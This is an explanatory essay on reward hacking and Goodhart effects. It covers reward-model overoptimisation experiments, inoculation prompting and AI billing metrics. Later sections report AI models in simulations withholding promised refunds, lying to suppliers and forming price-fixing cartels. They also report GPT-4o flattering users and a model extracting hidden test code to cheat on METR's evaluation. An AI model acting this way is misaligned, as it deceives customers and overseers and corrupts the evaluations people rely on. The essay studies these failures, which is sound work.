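Wells Fargo set targets for referrals as well as sales. A referral, in which one employee sends a customer to another who might sell them something, is closer to an activity than a result. The bank's investigators had one category for invalid referrals, such as claiming credit for merely directing a customer to the right place, and another for crediting a referral or sale to a colleague who needed it.

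The Wells Fargo report gives totals with and without these two categories. The difference shows that in the last quarter of 2013 they accounted for 419 of 1,469 allegations, or 29%, and for 108 of 447 dismissals and resignations. In some cases staff had credited real sales to the wrong person, so the number of false referrals was lower. The figures still show that staff can have reason to falsify activity records when a bonus or a colleague's position depends on them.

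The consultants excluded these cases from their count of misconduct likely to have affected customers. A false referral deceives the employer, and the customer may never know about it. The same is true when a pharmaceutical representative stays at home but logs a visit to a doctor. A regulator whose job is to protect customers has little reason to pursue either, so official cases are a poor guide to how common false records are. Researchers who interviewed salespeople have identified falsified data as a common kind of gaming, but interviews depend on what people are willing to describe and don't give a rate.

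An employer could learn more by contacting a random sample of customers from its activity records and asking whether the call or visit took place. It could also look for useless activity by comparing the whole team's sales per logged call before and after introducing a target. If 50 salespeople average four sales each a month, luck typically moves the team's total of 200 by only about 14. If everyone replaced a fifth of their useful calls with useless ones, the team would lose about 40 sales a month. The manager would probably notice within a month or two, but couldn't tell from the total who was making the useless calls.

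## Experiments that train AI models on imperfect rewards

A developer can train copies of one model on different rewards, whereas a sales manager can't rerun the same month with a different target. The developer can also record both the proxy and a separate measure of the goal during training. That separate measure is hard to find, because a developer who could easily measure the goal would train on it in the first place.

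In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replace human judges with a model. Researchers still use their design.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion adjustable values, called it the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion adjustable values. Scoring an answer with the gold model costs very little, so the researchers could check the gold score at every stage. Using human judges for this would be far too expensive.

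The researchers optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n selection*, the model writes n answers to the same request and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, they train the model on the proxy's scores.

Both methods move the answers away from what the model would originally have written. The usual measure of this distance is the *KL divergence*, K. For each answer that the optimised system gives, work out how many times likelier the answer has become, and take the natural logarithm. K is the average of these logarithms. If every answer the system gives has become exactly twice as likely, K is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n selection there is a formula,

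K = log n − (n − 1)/n,

so K is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of K. Best-of-n selection followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R(d) is the average gold score, with the starting model's score set to zero. Broadly, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both values depend on the method and the proxy. The second formula can't be right very close to the start, because it gives an infinite slope there.

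The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). Beyond that point, a better proxy score goes with worse answers, which is overoptimisation. At d = α/β, twice as far out, the answers are no better than they were at the start. Suppose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
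| About 150 | 2 | 0.8 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.6 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

A developer who stopped at 6 answers would have three-quarters of the possible gain. Going from 150 answers to 22,000 takes nearly 150 times as much computation and loses a quarter of the possible gain.

For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The curve falls more gently after the peak because log d grows more slowly than d.

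Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data up to the best of 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment up to the best of 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. They tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted, and they don't claim to know why the curves have these shapes.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, the proxies did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

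The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and gold scores ended up almost the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits its reward more, but the experiment compared only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

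Distance is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. A training step can change a model in ways that affect neither score but still add to K.

### The four variants in the curves

Gao and colleagues use Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants to interpret the curves. If the proxy's only flaw were normally distributed random error, the gold score would lag behind the proxy score but never fall, so they link the regressional variant to the first part of the curve. They think the eventual fall comes mostly from the extremal variant, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because they score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

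They expect causal failures to look like regressional ones in their data. They say their experiments don't capture the adversarial variant, because the models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warn that the curves may break down once models can.

This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. They didn't sort the bad answers by what had gone wrong, and two coefficients can't separate four causes.

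### How much optimisation the data can support

The original experiment found no simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, look for one. In their theory, gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the developer has M comparisons. The average gain over the starting model can then be no more than

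σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit. The developer should therefore let K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n selection, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as much data supports about ten times as many candidate answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score reached with each. This score rose linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the relationship explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Returns diminish quickly, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but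 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and it fitted slightly better than the square root when the researchers made the labels noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies.

The theory also predicts that if the proxy is the best possible estimate from the data, the gold score levels off as optimisation continues. The score falls, as it did in the earlier experiment, only if the proxy is a worse estimate than the data allows.

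### What a gold reward model leaves out

A fixed gold model makes it easy to measure how poorly the proxy copies it. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy must be a poor copy. But the experiment can't measure how poorly the gold model matches people's judgements, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation.

An example from their paper suggests that the second gap can be large. They asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 30,000, it picked an answer describing a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", which had a higher gold score of 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence about averages, but "better" on the curves means a higher score from this model.

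The gold model was also built like the proxies, so they may share errors that people would notice. Optimisation can exploit a shared error without lowering the gold score, so performance measured against what people want could peak earlier than the curves suggest. Aouad and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking their gold model and proxies from different model families.

People are also less consistent than a gold model. Aouad and colleagues simulated this by drawing labels at random, with labels more likely to be reversed when the two answers were closely matched. About a third of the labels changed, and the peak still grew in much the same way. But human mistakes aren't purely random. If judges regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, training the proxy on more comparisons will only make it reproduce that preference more accurately. Neither team tested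 its curves against human judgements, and Aouad and colleagues used their proxies only to select or reweight answers from an existing model, not to train a language model.

### Not every proxy produces a peak

An imperfect proxy need not lead to overoptimisation. If a reward model gives every answer exactly five points too many, its scores are wrong, but it still ranks the answers correctly. Wahi (2026) makes this point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* and cites research describing several ways the true score can change during optimisation. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on where the proxy's errors lie among the answers that optimisation favours.

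*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic. The survey proposes the *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. First, developers compress a complicated goal into a simple score, so good and bad answers can score the same. Training then pushes the model towards whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Finally, the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, which can leave their shared blind spots in place.

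The survey also sorts reward hacking by what the model exploits:

| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that often go with good answers | Padding an answer or flattering the user |
| Representation | A score that ignores how the model reached its answer | Guessing, then inventing the reasoning |
| Evaluator | Weaknesses of a particular judge | Hiding errors where the judge won't look |
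| Environment | The tools and records that produce the score | Rewriting a software test |

The levels are a useful reminder that a mathematical or software check can be objective and still be unsafe. If it checks only the final answer, a correct guess scores as well as a proof. The hypothesis is harder to accept as stated. Wang and colleagues call reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising under such compression, but compression can be harmless, as in the earlier example of a single score for speed and care. They also say that hacking escalates as models become more capable. That may be true of rewriting tests, which a weak model can't do, but Gao and colleagues didn't find this when they compared two sizes of model.

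Reward hacking can also occur without training. Wahi describes a deployed system whose instructions were revised automatically. One revision raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

### Legal answers without an answer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, deliberately chose a bad proxy. They trained the model Qwen3-8B on American legal questions with yes-or-no answers, and rewarded it for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, but not for answering correctly. Since each question had a known answer, they could measure accuracy directly, without a gold model.

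| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses that gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length, in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from responses that never answered yes or no. The model may have been as good at law as before, but it answered only 35 questions after training, which is too few to tell. On a smaller test, it answered five questions and got one right.

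Sahoo and Shenk suggest that the model may have learned not to commit to an answer, or may have run out of room to give one. They had asked for the answer on the last line and cut every response off at 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The reward for length kept growing until about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. By the end of training, responses filled all 256 tokens, so even a response that was about to give an answer would have been cut off first.

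They also prove that never answering is an optimal response to this reward. The proof mostly establishes a tie, because a long essay that ends in "Answer: Yes" scores the same as an equally long one that doesn't. An essay without an answer scores higher only if it is longer. The simpler explanation therefore seems to be that the model runs out of room before it answers. Both explanations are cases of reward hacking, but they need different fixes. If the model runs out of room, putting the answer first and capping the reward for length would solve the problem. If it has learned not to answer, it would need a reward for answering or for being right.

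Accuracy showed no early improvement in this experiment. On a separate set of 84 questions, it was 50% after 15 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45, while the proxy score rose. This pattern resembles Wahi's case of a fall from the start, and it makes sense because the reward ignored correctness.

The checks the researchers added weren't much use. One scored how lawyerly a response looked, but the score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose to its maximum along with the reward. Another tested whether citations had a plausible form, but only looking the cases up would show whether they exist. All 12 case names it extracted after training passed, and the most frequent, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times.

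### Training a model to sell

The experiment closest to a sales team is in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025). Two models, Llama and Qwen, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for electronics from real product descriptions. For each product, 20 simulated customers with different personalities, all played by a third model, compared two pitches and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments.

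The customers saw the pitches but not the product descriptions, so they had no way to catch a false claim. After the second kind of training, one pitch described a watch case as silicone although its description mentioned no such material. Another model compared the pitches with the descriptions and flagged misrepresentation:

| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
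|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure comes from the top row of their table and the second from the row below it, so no single model did both. The 6.3% means that the model beat an even split of contests by 6.3 percentage points, while the 14.0% is a relative rise, from 2.28% to 2.60%.

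The evidence for sales is weak. If El and Zou checked one pitch for each of their 1,024 test products, Llama's misrepresentations rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's rose from about 9 to 13 or 15, which could also be chance. Qwen had the larger relative increase in misrepresentations but won hardly any more contests, so its false claims didn't lead to many sales.

They ran the same experiment on election messages and social media posts. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% with the first kind of training and 4.8% with the second, increases that are hard to attribute to chance. Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 6.6% and 5.5%, respectively. Harmful content increased in the other cases, including disinformation in both models' election messages. Training on an audience's choices can therefore make a model less honest,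 but the size and direction of the effect depend on the model and the task.

The training also applied little optimisation pressure. El and Zou did one round of picking the better of two pitches, which corresponds to a K of about 0.19. A company that trained on real sales for months would apply far more pressure, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen then.

El and Zou checked their simulated customers against people, who chose the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. This match is reassuring about the proxy, but it doesn't show whether the model met the goal of honest selling. El and Zou asked people which pitch would make them more likely to buy, which doesn't test whether the pitch is true.

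### Penalising distance and stopping early

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for distance, so that training maximises

proxy score − λK,

where λ is the price of moving away from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model near familiar answers, where the proxy is most reliable.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping early. At any given distance, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, but the proxy score was higher with it, so the proxy overstated the improvement by more. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their settings.

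*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. The two findings are compatible, because training without a penalty can continue well past the point where real performance peaks, and stopping sooner might have helped just as much. The same paper also describes a reward model adjusted to be less likely to overrate unfamiliar answers, and reports that the penalty is unnecessary when this model is used.

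A penalty also limits useful learning. *ODIN* (2024) studies models that write longer and longer answers because reward models favour length. It found that a larger penalty restrained the length, but the model stayed closer to where it started and scored worse in comparisons of quality. Ignoring any reward above a set limit also reduced the reward hacking.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose that, under the starting model, the error exceeds x with a chance of 1/x³, so an error above a million has a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸. Now suppose training makes the model give an answer with an error that large to one request in a thousand, and changes nothing else. The average proxy score rises by at least 1,000 points, but K is only about 0.03, less than for choosing the better of two answers. No ordinary penalty on K would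 prevent this, and the answers may be no better than before. If the errors are instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving answers with errors above 10 to one request in a thousand makes K slightly larger and raises the average score by only about 0.01 points, so the penalty works. It should also work for the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, which were mostly light-tailed.

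A developer can't use the proxy score to decide when to stop training, since it keeps rising after the quality of the answers has peaked. The developer could instead ask people to compare answers from several stages of training, which is expensive but needs far fewer human judgements than training on them directly. Sahoo and Shenk's model would have failed such a test within 45 steps, even though its training included a small distance penalty.

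Another option is to collect fresh comparisons during training and build a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a given distance d into k equal stages would add βd × log k to the final gold score in reinforcement learning, or about 1.4βd with four stages. They assume that α and β stay the same at every stage, but didn't test this. Rebuilding the reward model also wouldn't reduce the regressional part of the problem.

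### Combining several reward models

Averaging several reward models might cover a blind spot in one of them, but only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose half the variance of each model's error is shared with the others and the rest is independent. Averaging four models then reduces the error variance by 37.5%. Averaging any number can't reduce it by more than 50%, because the shared errors remain and optimisation can still exploit them.

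*Helping or Herding?* (2023) finds that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, and describes several hacks that got past every model in the group. An earlier study by Coste and colleagues reported more optimistic results, but it used labels from a model, while *Helping or Herding?* used human judgements. That difference is one more reason not to rely only on a simulated gold standard.

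*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit for AI judges. A model trained on its own evaluation of its answers to school maths problems first improved, then became less accurate while its reward kept rising. Using a group of judges made the reward smoother, but accuracy still fell late in training because the model had found answers that all the judges wrongly rated highly.

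### Asking for the exploit during training

The remaining remedy leaves the faulty reward or data in place and changes the instructions. In *inoculation prompting*, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. This is meant to teach the model to cheat when asked, instead of in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) trained a model on programming solutions that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its expected output but failed on other inputs. When the training instructions asked for such solutions, the model later cheated less and wrote more correct programs than a model trained without that request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from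 changing the prompt.

The method is sensitive to wording. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations in which it always agreed with the user's solution to a maths problem. Telling the model to "behave" as if the solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but telling it to "respond" that way was far less effective. Wichers and colleagues found that requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better, which at least helps developers rule out the weakest requests.

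Their experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own examples, and an instruction to cheat may lead it to cheat far more. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles along with a file that tested their answers, so a model could rewrite the test instead of solving the puzzle. With an inoculating instruction, two models exploited the loophole almost every time during training, but they almost never did so after the instruction was removed. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that other work found only partial protection in reinforcement learning.

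A trained model can still cheat on request, and anyone who types something like the original instruction may bring the behaviour back. This matters because Anthropic has used the method to train its Claude models. Africa and Holmes replace the English request with an invented token that users can't type, and delete the token before release. In one test they trained models on reckless advice about extreme sports, which can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. When they typed the English request, 32% of the answers from the model inoculated in English were harmful, compared with 0.1% from the model inoculated with the invented token.

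The behaviour remains in the model but is harder to bring out. An attacker with access to the model's internal values brought much of it back in two of the three models tested. The token also did little to reduce how often models agreed with users' wrong answers to maths problems. One model agreed 29.8% of the time without inoculation, 27.4% with the token, and 17.7% with a request written in English.

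## AI systems at work in customer service, sales and tests

When a company puts a trained model to work, the reward from its training is only one of the measures that affect customers. The model's vendor may charge per problem solved, and the company may write a target into the model's instructions. If an AI support agent treats a customer badly, the cause could be its training, its instructions, or a choice by the people who designed the product.

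Two comparisons help to separate the effects of training from those of instructions. If several models get the same instructions and behave differently, the difference comes from the models, and so probably from how developers trained them. If one model behaves differently when its instructions change, the difference comes at least partly from the instructions. Most reports on systems in use come from companies that build or sell them, and few make either comparison.

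### Paying for each resolution

Intercom, a customer-service software company, sells businesses an AI support agent called Fin and charges $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a page in Intercom's help centre, a conversation counts as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution". A business therefore pays when a frustrated customer leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person.

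Suppose Fin answers 1,000 of a shop's customers. 300 say thank you, 300 leave satisfied without replying, 100 leave annoyed without replying, and 300 ask for a person. Intercom would count 700 resolutions and charge $693, or 99 cents each. But Fin has solved only 600 problems, so each one costs the shop about $1.16. The extra 17 cents may matter less than the misleading resolution rate. A shop that cuts staff because Intercom reports that Fin resolves 70% of conversations will have too few people to help the customers who come back.

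Intercom does exclude some silent customers. It charges nothing if Fin only returned a greeting, or if the customer went quiet after Fin asked a clarifying question. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. The charge presumably stands if the customer starts a new conversation, or gives up and phones the shop. Intercom could also charge for the new conversation, much as support staff can close a ticket early and open another when the customer calls back.

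The rules for customers who ask for a person are harder to defend. Intercom says it doesn't charge for these conversations, but a client can set Fin to collect information before a person takes over. If the customer stops replying before providing it, Sher explains, the conversation still counts as resolved and the client pays.

*Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, a page by Stripe, which handles Intercom's billing, gives a more flattering account, in which clients pay only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. This doesn't match Intercom's current rules, though it may have been true when Fin launched in 2023.

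Other sellers also count silence as a resolution. SparrowDesk (2026) records an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves without replying. Zendesk has changed its definition after complaints. In May 2024 a client asked on Zendesk's discussion page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* why the count included conversations where the user "just left" with the problem clearly unresolved. Zendesk replied that it counted a resolution if a customer had clicked a link to a help article and nobody had replied on the ticket for 72 hours. It added that staff and customers settle over 90% of tickets within that time. But that figure covers tickets in general, and doesn't show how many customers who opened an article and went quiet had found their answer. Another client reported on a Zendesk page that even an out-of-hours message with a link to a contact form had counted as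 a resolution.

Before May 2026, Zendesk also used AI to check whether the bot's reply was relevant. Under the rules it introduced that month, a language model reads the conversation after 72 hours of silence and judges whether the customer got a satisfactory answer. If so, Zendesk calls the conversation a "verified resolution" and deducts it from the client's allowance. If not, Zendesk calls it a "contained resolution", which the client doesn't pay for.

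This is an improvement, because Zendesk no longer gets paid just because a customer stops replying. But the checking model has only the text of the conversation to go on. If a bot tells a customer to restart the router and the customer doesn't reply, the text is the same whether or not the broadband comes back. Zendesk also runs the check and gets paid when a conversation passes, so a client has good reason to want an independent one.

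The billing rule sets what the seller earns from a silent customer, however the model was trained, so none of this requires the AI agent to game anything. The incentive falls on the seller, who has some control over how easily a customer can reach a person. The documents don't show that any seller has made it harder to reach a person in order to raise its income. But if a seller also trained its model on billed resolutions, training would favour any answer after which customers go quiet, including answers that make them give up.

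Fin also does sales work. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a potential buyer meets the client's criteria and passes them on, for example by booking a sales call, and $0.99 when it decides that they don't. If 20 out of 100 people meet the criteria, the correct bill is $279. If Fin wrongly passes on ten more, the bill rises by $90 and the client's sales staff waste time on ten calls. The number of qualified leads is close to an activity metric, and Intercom's own software counts them. But the client writes the criteria and its salespeople speak to many of the leads, so it would probably notice these errors sooner than it would notice customers silently giving up.

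A client could check assumed resolutions the way the fundraising company checked pledges. Intercom lets clients look up every conversation they paid for, so a shop could contact 100 randomly chosen customers who left without replying. If 25 still had their problem, the share among all such customers would probably be between about 17% and 34%. Independent checks of this kind are hard to find, and without them a seller's resolution rate mainly measures how often customers stopped asking.

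### Helping a customer and failing the test

Developers often test AI support agents on simulated customers. In τ²-bench, a common test of this kind, a model has to serve customers over several messages while following a company's rules. In one scenario, a distressed customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's rules forbid.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes how its model got round the rule. The airline let all passengers change cabin, and let passengers in the better cabins change flights. The model proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. The expected answer was a refusal, so the test marked this as a failure. The model's system card, a document about its testing, describes another route. The model cancelled the old ticket and booked a new one for the right dates, on the grounds that this was not a modification.

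Goodhart's law usually concerns high scores that hide poor results. Here the score fell while the customer got what they wanted, so the model wasn't gaming the test. It is less clear whether the model served the airline. If the rule exists to make passengers pay for flexibility, an upgrade at the normal price achieves that. But the system card mentions that the model could move the passenger back to the cheaper cabin afterwards, in which case the airline might have provided the flexibility for free.

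Anthropic's launch announcement calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that similar behaviour elsewhere could count as reward hacking. The system card describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, which seems to better describe what a business would need to worry about.

The behaviour seems to have come from training, since nobody told the model to look for loopholes and it appeared in several versions that Anthropic tested. Anthropic attributes it to empathy, because the model's written reasoning included references to customers' distress and the word "heartbreaking" about one bereavement. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of what produced its answer. There is stronger evidence for the effect of instructions, since the model stopped using the loopholes when Anthropic reworded the policy to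 state that its purpose was to prevent every route to a modification.

Anthropic advises against using the airline section to compare models. An earlier version of the test had other faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a Princeton University page, keeps only 26 of its 50 airline tasks. Some of the others were too vague, some had wrong details in the answer key, and some had a key that required the agent to break the airline's rules, such as by cancelling a flight that the policy says it can't cancel. A model can pass this last kind of task only by breaking the policy, so a developer who trained on the scores would be teaching the model to ignore it.

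### A shop told to maximise its bank balance

Vending-Bench 2, by the company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, negotiates with suppliers by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, this balance, averaged over five runs, is also the only headline score.

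TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". A refund lowers the business's balance immediately, while refusing one loses money only if unhappy customers buy less later. The model finished with $8,017, compared with the $4,967 that Anthropic reports for Opus 4.5.

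Withheld refunds probably explain little of that improvement. The model's review of its year, as quoted by the fan site Claude World, listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. If the saving was $400, it made up about 13% of the gain over Opus 4.5. False claims to suppliers may have contributed more. In one case the model falsely told a supplier that it bought only from them, and got a 40% price cut.

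This is closer to Steven Kerr's folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another than to gaming, because the instructions made the bank balance the goal. Kerr would presumably blame whoever wrote them. A model might also treat the simulation as a game in which bluffing is fair, as it is in poker. But the instructions didn't tell the model to promise refunds and keep the money. A company that gives a similar target to an agent with real customers has reason to worry about the same result.

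Andon Labs has tested several models with the same goal. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing schemes, though less than earlier models, and that the company found no case of the deception it had seen before. Since the goal hadn't changed, the improvement probably came from the model's training rather than its instructions.

Opus 4.8 also earned less. Honesty may have cost it money, but it did worse on another of the company's tests, Blueprint-Bench 2, so a general loss of ability could explain part of the drop in earnings.

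The improvement didn't last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that a later model, Claude Fable 5, told a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that didn't exist. It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, the model formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six runs of a version of the test in which models compete, or about $1.42 a run. It is hard to judge how stingy this was without knowing how much customers had asked for. The reported price-fixing is more informative. The model noted at one point that fixing prices could break American competition law but later proposed price floors anyway, which suggests that the problem wasn't a lack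 of knowledge.

Andon Labs' comparisons show that models differ under the same pressure, but not which part of the training made the difference, because the finished models differ in many ways. El and Zou instead measured false claims before and after training models on winning sales pitches. Another useful test would be to keep the model the same and change its instructions, for example by telling it to maximise the balance while paying every refund it has promised. If the model then pays, the original wording was much of the problem.

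There is less evidence from real shops than from simulations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. The model was older than those in the simulations, its instructions were more mildly worded, and its customers were real people in its developer's office. Any of these factors could explain any difference in conduct between it and the models in the simulations.

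### Thumbs up for flattery

Training on a proxy does seem to have changed GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

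A small shift in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 6 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs reward gives them 5 and 8. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 6 − w

flattering: 5 + 3w.

The frank answer scores higher as long as the thumbs reward has less than a quarter of the weight. At 30%, the flattering answer scores 5.9 and the frank one 5.7, so training starts pushing the model towards flattery, even though the main reward is still higher for the frank answer by the same margin as before.

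OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Its usual tests looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well. It now calls this the wrong decision and has committed to blocking future releases on testers' judgements like these, even when the numbers look good.

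An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users like an answer at first and later regret following it, but it won't help when they remain happy to have been flattered.

No instruction asked for flattery, so training is the likely cause. It is less certain how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and the update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Retraining the model with only the thumbs data removed would give a much better estimate. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce much of the harm. As in the airline case, clearer instructions could at least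 partly hold back a tendency that training had produced.

### A test result that depends on cheating

Tests themselves can become targets, and a model that cheats can make the result almost meaningless. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. The result depended on how it counted attempts in which the model had cheated:

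| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

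How evaluators count cheating attempts can change a model's measured time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, succeeding three times and failing three times without cheating, and cheating the other four times. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Its time horizon would then be shorter than 20 hours, exactly 20 hours or longer than 20 hours, respectively. In METR's test, excluding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

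METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheated runs as failures underrates a model that could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes measures how well it passes tests by any means. METR instead used other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its leading rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, which makes the conclusion less independent. It also had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

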